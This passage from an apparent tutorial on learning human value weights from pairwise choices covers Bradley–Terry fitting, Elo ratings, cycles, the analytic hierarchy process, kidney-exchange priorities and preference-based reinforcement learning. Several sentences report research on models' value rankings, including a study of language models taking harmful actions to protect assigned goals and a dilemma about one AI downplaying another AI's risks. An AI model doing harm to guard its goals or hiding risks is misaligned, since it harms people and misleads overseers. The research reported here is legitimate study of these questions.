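The slope of log *σ*(*z*) is 1 − *σ*(*z*), so the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase in *L*, is

∇*L*(*w*) = Σ (1 − *p*) *d*,

where *p* is the probability that the current weights give to the answer the person actually gave. Each answer raises the weights of the values on which the chosen option was better and lowers the others. An answer that the weights already made nearly certain has almost no effect, and one that they made unlikely has a large one. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so a program that keeps climbing will reach the top if there is one. (Where a step would make a weight negative, the program can set it to zero.)

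Suppose a driver chooses 20 times between the highway and the city centre, and 20 times between the two routes in pair 2 from the previous section, where the faster route scores 0.4 higher on efficiency and 0.6 lower on sustainability. The driver picks the highway 11 times in the first comparison and the faster route 11 times in the second. The program starts with both weights at 1.

| | Highway over city centre | Faster over greener route (pair 2) |
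|---|---|---|
| Difference on efficiency | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Difference on sustainability | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Chance under the starting weights | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Expected choices in 20 | 12.45 | 9.00 |
| Actual choices in 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Actual minus expected | −1.45 | +2.00 |

Repeated answers to the same question can be added together, so the gradient is the last row multiplied by the differences and summed. For efficiency it is (−1.45)(−0.3) + (2.00)(0.4) = 1.23, and for sustainability (−1.45)(0.8) + (2.00)(−0.6) = −2.36. A step of one tenth of the gradient moves the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.12 and 0.76. Efficiency now has the larger weight because the driver chose the faster routes more often than equal weights predicted.

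The steps end where the gradient is zero, which here means the expected choices match the actual ones. Both questions then have a chance of 11/20, and the weights are 2.01 and 1.00, almost exactly those of the original driver. When each option has its own score instead, the same condition requires every option's expected number of wins to equal its actual number.

This close recovery of the weights is partly luck. The standard error of the efficiency weight is about 3.2, which is larger than the weight itself. If the highway had won 10 times instead of 11, the estimates would have been 1.15 and 0.43. The first step had already achieved 80% of the possible gain in log-likelihood while the weights were still far from their final values. The two questions pose almost the same trade-off from opposite sides, so many pairs of weights fit the answers about equally well. Reducing the standard error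 to 0.5 by repeating these two questions would take about 1,650 answers.

Standard statistical software can fit this model because it is logistic regression on differences. Adding a constant to the sum accounts for a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. Butler and Whelan describe this tendency in taste tests and compare it to home advantage in sport.

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same likelihood to choices between mobile phone contracts. It gives each criterion a curve instead of a fixed weight, so the tenth unit can count for less than the first. The researchers also recorded how long each choice took and used an eye tracker to measure how long people looked at each criterion. A slow choice suggests that the two contracts were close in value, and a long look suggests that the criterion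 mattered. In their experiment with 30 people, the extra data brought the learned models closer to people's actual preferences.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit alignment scores to graded answers by replacing 1 − *p* with the grade minus *p*. They treat the Bradley–Terry formula as an exact conversion between score differences and grades, so a single grade of 0.55 gives a difference of 0.2. Learning this difference from plain choices would take thousands of repetitions, but grades are only this informative if people can give them so precisely. In their later work on societies, they use the Bradley–Terry model for both single-value and overall comparisons, and learn alignment scores and weights together.

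### Elo ratings

Chess ratings use a shortcut devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and predicted results, and the opponent's rating changes by the opposite amount. This update is a gradient step on a single answer. With a constant of 20, a win for the highway over the city centre would raise its rating by 9 points, because its predicted chance of winning was 55%, and a loss would lower it by 11. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the difference of 0.2 between the routes is about 35 points.

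The shortcut needs no record of past games, and it tracks changes in players' strength. However, it uses each result only once, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. They also never fully converge, because the constant doesn't shrink. A program could update value weights the same way after every answer, but with a few hundred stored answers there is little reason to, since a full fit takes only a moment.

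### When the estimate runs off to infinity

If a player has never lost, the Bradley–Terry model's best estimate of their score is infinite, because any finite score leaves some chance of losing and a higher one always fits the record better. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are all finite exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The scores are finite and unique (once one of them is fixed) exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

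Comparisons can link all the items and still not give finite estimates. If A beat B and B beat C, arrows drawn from winner to loser link all three, but none lead back to A. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that Ford's condition can be checked only after the answers are in, so no design can guarantee it in advance. Butler and Whelan warn that when the condition fails, a fitting program often runs until it reaches its limit on the number of steps. They recommend tracing the arrows before fitting. If arrows lead both ways between two items, directly or through others, the estimated odds are finite. If they lead only one way, the item they start from has an estimated chance of 1 of beating the other. If no path connects the two, the data do not constrain the chance at all.

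For value weights, the estimate is finite only if every possible set of weights disagrees with at least one answer. A perfectly consistent person's answers, which statisticians call *separable*, therefore give no finite estimate. The driver in the previous section gave five answers that all agree with weights of 2 and 1. The joint probability of those answers is 5% under these weights, 48% under weights of 20 and 10, and almost 100% under weights of 200 and 100. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, and it approaches 1 for any ratio between 1.5 and 2.5.

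The usual remedy is a *prior*, a distribution that makes very large values unlikely before any answers arrive. In *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, Mattos and Ramos (2021) give each score a normal prior centred on zero, which produces usable estimates even where the likelihood has no maximum. The size of the weights then depends a good deal on the prior. Graded answers also avoid the problem, because a grade strictly between 0 and 1 gives each option part of a win. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can therefore recover the alignment scores of trajectories up to a constant as long as a chain of comparisons links every pair of trajectories.

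Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that connection is also a matter of degree. For weighted sums, their measure reduces to how much the compared pairs vary in the direction in which they vary least, which is low for the 40 answers above. They also trained models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections of preference data, then tested them all on general requests. The two safety-focused collections were poorly connected to the test questions and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%, while the two broader ones gave 78% and 82%. Connection did not fully determine accuracy, since the best-connected collection gave only the second-highest.

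### Preferences that go in circles

A model with one score per option cannot represent a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Yet a sensible rule can produce one. Suppose a driver compares routes two at a time and picks the one that is better on more values. The routes rank A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on comfort, and C, A, B on sustainability. Then A beats B on speed and sustainability, B beats C on speed and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and sustainability. Each route wins one comparison and loses one, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and assigns a probability of one half to every choice, although the driver's rule fully determines each one.

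Bradley–Terry also rules out much milder patterns. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 78% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity*, a property of all models based on score differences, requires only that A beat C at least 70% of the time, the higher of the two figures. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only at least 50%, which is enough to rank the options even when people's answers violate Bradley–Terry.

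Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point to well-documented cycles in animal dominance, games and human judgment. Their model splits the log odds of each pair into a difference between scores and a cyclic part. Suppose the log odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. Scores alone would require 2.0 for A over C. The model instead gives score differences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, plus a cyclic part of 0.5 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. The options still rank A, B, C. Singh and Davidov (2026) note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates, so a failed test of the scores-only model doesn't prove that no ranking exists.

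Allowing cycles adds many parameters. Ten options have 45 pairs, which Bradley–Terry describes with 9 free scores, while the cyclic part needs up to 36 more parameters. Okahara and colleagues use a prior that shrinks these towards zero unless the data support larger values. They tested the model on animal dominance, not on moral or practical choices. The model can also use features of a pair to explain a cycle, which could help where values are the cause. Mixture models, another extension, which Fang and colleagues review, assume several sets of scores because pooled answers can form a cycle even when each person's answers are consistent.

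When a researcher fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to choices that don't follow it, the result is the version of the model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated choices, some of which followed the model and some of which did not. After about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model and 6.6 when they did not, and part of the latter error would remain however much data they added. Because the fit depends on how often each pair appears, two researchers who question the same person about different pairs can arrive at different value weights, even with unlimited answers.

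## Three ways to get from answers to priorities among values

As the driver's choice of the highway showed, an answer about options doesn't always reveal which value matters more. Researchers get priorities from answers in three ways. Some ask people to compare the values themselves. Others list the values behind each option, count a win for each value behind the chosen option, and rate the values by their wins. Still others score how well each option serves each value and fit the weights that best predict the choices, as in the weighted form of the Bradley–Terry model. The methods rest on different assumptions and can rank the same person's values differently.

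### Asking about the values themselves

The best-known method of direct comparison is the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. It asks how many times as important one value is as another, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose a driver answers that efficiency is 2 times as important as sustainability, that sustainability is 3 times as important as comfort, and that efficiency is 4 times as important as comfort. The answers and their reciprocals fill a matrix, in which each entry gives the importance of the row's value relative to the column's:

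| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Comfort | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Sustainability | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Comfort | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

No set of weights fits all three answers, because the first two imply that efficiency is 6 times as important as comfort and the driver said 4. Saaty's compromise is the matrix's main *eigenvector*, the list of positive weights that the matrix multiplies by a constant, *λ*. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) notes that with three values, the geometric mean of each row gives the same result. For efficiency, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. The other two rows give 1.14 and 0.44, and dividing each of the three means by their sum gives the weights in the table. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) mentions a simpler approximation that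 many applications use. It divides each column by its sum and averages across the rows, which here changes no weight by more than about 0.001.

The consistency check uses the constant *λ*, which equals the number of values, *n*, when the answers agree perfectly and exceeds it otherwise. Here *λ* is 3.018, so the inconsistency index, (*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1), is 0.009. Saaty divides this by the average index of matrices filled at random from the scale, which is 0.52 for three values. The ratio is about 0.02, well below his limit of 0.1. The check is lenient, since this driver could have given any whole number from 3 to 9 as the last answer and still passed.

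With four or more values, the eigenvector can also give a different ranking when the question is how much *less* important each value is instead of how much *more* important. The two rankings should match. Bozóki and Csató show a matrix of five items, with an acceptable ratio of 0.08, for which the two versions disagree about which item comes first. The geometric mean gives the same ranking either way, which is a good reason to prefer it.

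A harder problem is interpreting the driver's "2 times as important". Weights depend on the units of the alignment scores, but the question mentions no amounts, so a program can't tell which units the driver had in mind. Direct comparison therefore assumes that people hold ratios between values in the abstract, and that those ratios suit whatever scale the alignment scores use. The analytic hierarchy process can supply its own scale by also having people compare the options on each value, then computing each option's share of that value from another matrix. However, these shares change when someone adds an option, much as range-scaled weights do.

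The consistency check can't detect any of this, because it only compares the driver's answers with one another. A better test is whether stated priorities predict choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI assistant's replies, such as factuality and safety, and had then scored 29,347 actual replies from 21 language models. People who rated a quality relatively high favoured replies from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a measure of the same quality computed from the text.

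So stated priorities can carry information about choices even when the grounding hides it. That information may still do little to improve predictions. In the same study, personal information of any kind improved the accuracy of predicting a choice by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. The median person had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual weights well.

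Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, build a decision system on direct ratings. They asked 40 people to rate six values, including curiosity, security and fairness, from 0 to 1, and then presented them with 11 household situations. The system combined each person's ratings with alignment scores for the possible actions, and its rankings matched people's choices better than those of several language models. Direct ratings are therefore a workable starting point, though comparing them with weights fitted to the same people's choices would be a harder test.

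### Counting wins, and how it fails

Win-counting needs only a list of the values behind each option. If a person reports a friend's misconduct, honesty and justice might each get a win over loyalty. After many such choices, the method ranks values by their number of wins, or by Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings computed from those wins. It assumes that each value behind the chosen option contributed to the choice.

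The assumption fails when the same options tend to serve the same values. Suppose a person's true weights are 3 for value A, 2 for C and 1 for B. In every dilemma, one option serves A and B and the other serves C, and each option scores 1 on the values it serves and 0 on the rest. The totals are 4 and 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person picks the first option about 88 times in 100. A and B are each credited with 88 wins and C with 12. B therefore ranks level with A and far above C, although C matters twice as much as B to this person. B wins this often only because it always appears with A, and on its own it would lose to C about 73 times in 100.

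Regression on the alignment scores doesn't solve the problem by itself. All 100 comparisons have the same differences in scores, +1 on A, +1 on B and −1 on C, so the answers determine only one quantity:

*w*_A + *w*_B − *w*_C = 2.

The true weights of 3, 1 and 2 satisfy this equation, but so do weights of 1, 3 and 2, which put B first. More answers to the same kind of question would make the estimate of the 2 in the equation more precise without showing which weights produce it. The advantage of regression is that other questions can resolve this ambiguity. The table adds 100 comparisons of B alone against C alone, and then 100 of A alone against C alone, with the expected number of wins in each case.

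| Comparisons so far | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | What regression can now determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 12 of 100 | *w*_A + *w*_B − *w*_C = 2 |
| Also B against C | 88 of 100 | 115 of 200 | 85 of 200 | *w*_A = 3, and *w*_C exceeds *w*_B by 1 |
| Also A against C | 161 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 112 of 300 | *w*_A = 3, *w*_B = 1, *w*_C = 2 |

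The second set of comparisons shows that C outranks B. We need the third set to tell whether C also outranks A, because weights of 3, 5 and 6 would fit the second set as well as the true weights do.

Win-counting still ranks B above C at the end, because B has won 58% of its contests and C has won 37%. Converting the wins into Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings wouldn't help, because B has beaten C in 115 of their 200 contests. The error occurs earlier, when the program turns a choice between two bundles of values into separate wins for each value. For every 100 dilemmas in which B appears alongside A, about 165 direct comparisons of B with C would be needed before C had beaten B more often than B had beaten C.

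Win-counting also ignores how much of each value is at stake, so it would have ranked sustainability first for the driver in the earlier five-pair example.

### Regression on known alignment scores

Regression makes up for both weaknesses, provided that the alignment scores are right, the list of values is complete and people's judgments roughly follow a weighted sum. Each of these conditions can fail. If a researcher overlooks B in the example above, the regression attributes B's contribution to A, so the first 100 answers seem to show that A outweighs C by 2 when the true difference is 1.

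Alignment scores also contain errors when they have to be estimated rather than measured with an instrument. Luo and colleagues trained a network to estimate how strongly a described situation involves each of their six values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network did better than the language models they tested, but it came within 0.2 of the reference score, a tenth of the scale's range, in only 67% of cases.

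Researchers can avoid much of this by building the options out of the attributes they want to weigh. In a *discrete choice experiment*, they vary the combinations of attributes and then regress people's choices on the attributes. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes such an experiment with 11 ethical attributes of AI systems. Its basic model is the *multinomial logit*, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to choices among several options. All but one of the attributes had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. The researchers also checked whether differences between cultures reflected different priorities or just less consistent answers, which shrink the estimated weights.

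### Kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, carried the whole procedure through to a decision. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm decides the matches. The researchers first asked 100 people which patient attributes should and should not count. People most often said that age (80 mentions), health behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44) should count. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

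The researchers then gave each attribute two levels, which makes eight possible patients. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people, recruited online, saw all 28 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each should get a single kidney, making 8,092 comparisons in total.

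Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model in two ways. The direct fit gives each patient profile its own strength, and the attribute-based fit computes the strength from the three attributes, as regression on alignment scores does. Both set the strongest profile's strength to 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Strength, direct fit | Strength from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
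| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

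(The published table appears to attach some of the attribute-based strengths to the wrong patients. In an attribute model, the strength for heavy drinking with cancer must be the product of the strengths for each alone, and 0.132 × 0.291 is 0.038. The table above restores that pattern.)

Both fits rank the patients in the same order, but the attribute-based fit needs only three numbers, while the direct fit needs seven. The logarithms of the strengths give weights of about 2.4 for being young, 2.0 for rarely drinking and 1.2 for having no cancer. The first group of participants had mentioned the attributes in the same order. Age has the largest weight in the pooled answers but not lexicographic priority, because the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks ranks above the 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

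Counting wins would have produced the same order here. Young patients won 69% of their comparisons on average, patients who rarely drink 66% and patients without cancer 59%. The study avoided the problem because it used every combination of attributes and every pair, so young patients were heavy drinkers as often as they were rare drinkers. Few collections of realistic dilemmas are balanced in this way.

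The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then picks the solution with the highest total patient score among those that reach this number. They hadn't asked anyone whether two patients of one kind should outrank three of another, so they didn't let the scores decide that. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and prioritising algorithms both matched about 62% of patients, but the prioritising algorithm matched patients with the top-ranked profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom-ranked profile. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own and their donors' blood types.

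Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones running from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The order of the patients was nearly all that mattered for breaking ties. They also warn against reading the original scores as amounts of moral importance. Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that people very predictably prefer the first patient, not that saving that patient is four times as important. They present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients and other affected people should have a say.

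### Ranking the values of language models

Researchers can put thousands of dilemmas to a language model at little cost, and they have mostly ranked models' values by counting how often each value wins. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 16 values drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 10,000 dilemmas that an advanced AI might face, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them for a collection called AIRiskDilemmas. Claude also listed the values behind each of the two actions in a dilemma. Human checkers reviewed 150 dilemmas and rated how well the listed values supported the actions, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

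Each choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other, and the researchers turn these results into Elo ratings. In one dilemma, an AI must decide whether to play down the risks of another AI that provides healthcare. Claude listed protection of human welfare, access to healthcare and compassionate care as values that favor playing them down, and AI safety, professional responsibility, truth-telling and long-term protection of humans as values that favor honest reporting. If a model reports honestly, all four values on that side win, even though any one of them might have decided the choice. Both sides also include some form of protection.

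Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models of early 2025, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because values share credit for a choice, privacy's high rank could mean that it strongly influences the models' choices or that it often appears beside another value that does. Regressing the choices on the lists of values would help distinguish these explanations, if the lists vary enough.

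The ratings can still be useful without being weights. Chiu and colleagues compared them with 28 models' scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Models with higher ratings for privacy tended to be safer (a rank correlation of 0.51), and models with higher ratings for care tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about one expected by chance. These correlations are what matter for an early-warning signal, but they don't establish that prioritizing care makes a model unsafe.

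Other studies avoid shared credit by assigning each option a single value. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each of the two options. They grouped the 2,288 values into four broad ones and gave the dilemmas to three models. A value's score is the average of its win rates against the other three, weighted equally regardless of how many dilemmas involve each pair.

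All three models ranked "benevolence and connection" last. "Exploration and growth" beat it and "security and stability", but its lead over "achievement and impact" was not statistically significant. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The rates varied by subject, with security winning more often and growth less often on the women's advice forum than on the careers forum.

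The researchers acknowledge that an option rarely serves just one value. When each option gets a single label, the labeller has to choose which value gets the credit. In the example with A, B and C, if GPT-4o had labelled the first option as A half the time and as B the other half, B would again have beaten C 88% of the time.

A study of household robots shows the importance of the dilemmas themselves. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave 8,707 household scenes to ten models that can process images. Each scene had about seven possible actions, with one main value per action. In one scene, a robot can clean up a slippery spill or comfort a crying woman. The researchers counted the chosen action's value as beating the value of every rejected action and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. Safety and accommodation of people's routines scored high, and privacy scored low.

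Privacy ranked at or near the top in AIRiskDilemmas. The two studies tested different models and defined their values differently, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But in both studies, privacy's rank depends on the dilemmas as well as the model. Keeping medical data confidential is a different consideration from turning a robot's camera away, and the alternatives also differ.

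### Stated priorities and neutral answers

Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which value in each possible pair of the 16 was more important. The stated rankings bore little relation to the rankings from choices, with correlations of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. The rankings from choices were also more consistent across types of dilemma than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, since counting wins can produce the same error every time.

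Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, found a similar gap in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared the models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire on ten basic values with the models' responses to concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition had higher relative priority in the conflicts than on the questionnaire in all ten models, while power and conformity had lower priority in nine. Here another model scored how strongly each response expressed a value, so counting wins can't have caused the shift.

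Part of the gap comes from forcing a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on AIRiskDilemmas with 24 models, but in some conditions also let them answer that two values were equal or that it depends. When asked directly about values, the models gave these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers excluded the neutral answers and ranked the values using the rest.

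This changed the stated rankings a great deal. For Llama 3.1 405B, their correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave so few definite answers that little was left to rank.

So the same model can appear to act on its stated priorities or to ignore them, depending on which answers the researchers allow. Dropping neutral answers from the direct questions seems reasonable because it removes preferences that the model holds weakly or not at all. But it also discards evidence, since frequent answers of "equal" suggest that two values have similar weights, and a statistical model of ties such as Davidson's could use them. "It depends" is arguably the correct answer when a question asks whether one value outweighs another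 without saying how much of each is at stake.

Mahajan and colleagues also instructed models to follow their own stated rankings in the dilemmas, which often made the match worse. Each model was told to find the highest-ranked value on each side and follow the higher of the two, which is close to a lexicographic rule. Even a model that obeyed perfectly might not have reproduced its stated ranking, because each choice would also have counted as a win for every lower-ranked value that supported the chosen action.

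Direct questions can nevertheless give stable results. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of goals a model might lose and another to comparisons of harms it might do. Leaving out any one wording of the question, or reversing the order of the options, hardly changed either ranking (correlations of at least 0.96). But each set of scores has its own arbitrary zero, so finding out whether a model would do a particular harm to keep a particular goal requires comparisons between goals and harms.

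The wording can also specify what happens to the option not chosen. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models to choose between 32 attributes, such as moral qualities and self-esteem, in all 496 possible pairs. In one version of the question, choosing an attribute leaves the other unaffected, while in another it reduces the other. Only the second version requires a sacrifice, so it is closer to a conflict between values.

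Models' answers also vary less than people's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put 14 choices between kidney patients to several models 60 times each. About 17% of people's answers had gone against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model. When answers are this consistent, a Bradley–Terry fit can have no finite estimates. A single ordering may also be the wrong thing to fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings together predict models' pairwise answers better than one does, in tests that included dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

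## Comparing trajectories, and the relation to preference-based reinforcement learning

Kidney patients and written dilemmas are single items, and a researcher can give each one a score for each value. An hour's work in a burning building is a long series of decisions that could go in a vast number of ways, so nobody can score them all in advance. The usual approach is to score single steps and add up the scores along the trajectory. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*τ*) is the total along trajectory *τ*, then

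P(*τ* over *τ*′) = *σ*(*R*(*τ*) − *R*(*τ*′)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with summed rewards in place of scores. With several values, *R* is the weighted sum of their separate reward functions. Suppose the city-centre route has three road segments, with efficiency rewards of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7 and sustainability rewards of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8. With weights of 2 and 1, the segments' combined rewards are −1.5, −1.9 and −2.2. They add up to −5.6, the same total the route had as a single item, because weighting the rewards before or after adding them up gives the same result. The sum also doesn't depend on timing, so a traffic jam at the start of the trip counts as much as one at the end.

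A driver's choice between two whole routes gives some information about their parts. Let *p* be the probability of the driver's actual choice under the current rewards. If the driver picks the highway route over the city-centre route, a gradient step to increase the log-likelihood raises the reward of each segment found only on the highway route in proportion to 1 − *p*, lowers the reward of each segment found only on the city-centre route by the same amount, and leaves shared segments unchanged. One answer isn't enough to identify which street the driver disliked, but many answers together can be, because other routes combine the same streets differently.

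### The training loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses this formula to train an agent (a program that acts in an environment) when nobody can write down a suitable reward. Researchers had tried the idea on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with large neural networks. In their method, the agent produces trajectories by acting under its current policy, and a person compares pairs of short clips from these trajectories and chooses the better clip in each pair. A reward function is then refitted to all the choices so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The process repeats with clips from the new policy.

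The clips lasted one or two seconds, and hired contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, and the program then discarded the pair. Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the formula gives almost no chance of a mistake when one clip is far better, but people sometimes make mistakes on easy pairs too.

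With 700 answers, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. The method also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, although no reward function for backflips existed. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

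Researchers have to keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The early clips came from an agent that hardly ever behaved this way, so the comparisons provided little information about whether long rallies were good. A reward function can fit every recorded comparison and still assign badly wrong rewards to behaviour that appears only once an agent starts to maximise it.

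Collecting answers during training requires a simulator or a machine that can safely try things out. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) avoided this requirement in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by drawing the pairs from stored recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The robot learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise from people's comparisons of short snippets, although no recording showed this behavior in full.

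Shin and colleagues also found that programs can do well on many standard tests of learning from stored data without a good reward. When they replaced every true reward with zero or another constant, the resulting policies did about as well or better. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned what people care about, at least when the stored data already contain good behaviour.

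### One reward, or one for each value

That weakness is tolerable when training a robot to do backflips, but value learning aims to describe what somebody cares about and how much. Researchers therefore change the setup. They learn a vector of rewards, with one component for each named value, and keep the weights separate so that a person can read and change them. The end product is the value system, which has to rank bad trajectories correctly as well as good ones. The process may also produce a policy, but a policy alone isn't enough.

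A single reward function merges the grounding with the weights. Take two road segments and the driver with weights of 2 and 1:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Combined, weights 2 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, clean segment | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Fast, dirty segment | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.3 |

A program that learns one reward from this driver's overall comparisons assigns −1.6 to both segments, which is enough to plan the driver's trips today. If the driver retires, is no longer in a hurry, and swaps the weights, a program with separate rewards can compute the last column immediately and avoid the dirty road. A program with the single reward has to collect new comparisons, because it has only the same value for both segments.

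The same happens when the meaning of a value changes. If the driver buys an electric car, the fast segment may no longer count as dirty. A program with separate rewards relearns sustainability and keeps the weights, whereas a program with one reward has to start again. A single reward also makes it harder to compare people. If a second driver's reward puts the fast segment far below the slow one, that driver may care more about fuel or may think that sustainability covers noise as well, and the reward fits both explanations equally well.

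Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues give these as reasons to treat alignment with human values as a problem with several objectives. Separating the values, however, requires someone to name them first and then supply evidence about each one. A single reward can be learned from overall answers alone and can reflect considerations that nobody listed.

### What demonstrations leave open

The evidence can come from comparisons or demonstrations. Demonstrations don't show how the demonstrator ranks the rejected options. The person in the opening section, for example, always did *a*, so we can't tell whether they prefer *b* or *c*. This is a serious problem for learning a grounding, because every state and action may have its own score, and a demonstrator who always acts well never visits most of them.

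This problem is less serious for learning weights once the grounding is known. Suppose the three actions score as follows on professionalism and proximity (saving as many lives as possible): 0.6 and 0.5 for *a*, 0.8 and −0.2 for *b*, and 0.1 and 0.7 for *c*. Choosing *a* over *b* implies that professionalism has less than 3.5 times the weight of proximity, and choosing *a* over *c* implies that it has more than 0.4 times the weight. These choices don't settle the order of *b* and *c*, since *b* is better only if the ratio exceeds about 1.29. But the same two weights apply in every other state, where the actions have different scores, so the person's choices there can narrow the range further. Choices in a few hundred states may narrow it enough to rank *b* and *c*, even though the person never chose either.

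Imperfect behaviour also helps. *Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, a common method, assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the total reward they can expect. If those totals are 2, 1 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, the person chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so the frequencies show that *b* is better than *c*. This works only if people's lapses follow that pattern. Watching a firefighter who never does anything reckless can't show which of two reckless acts is worse, but a direct comparison can, without anyone having to do either.

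### The Firefighters experiment

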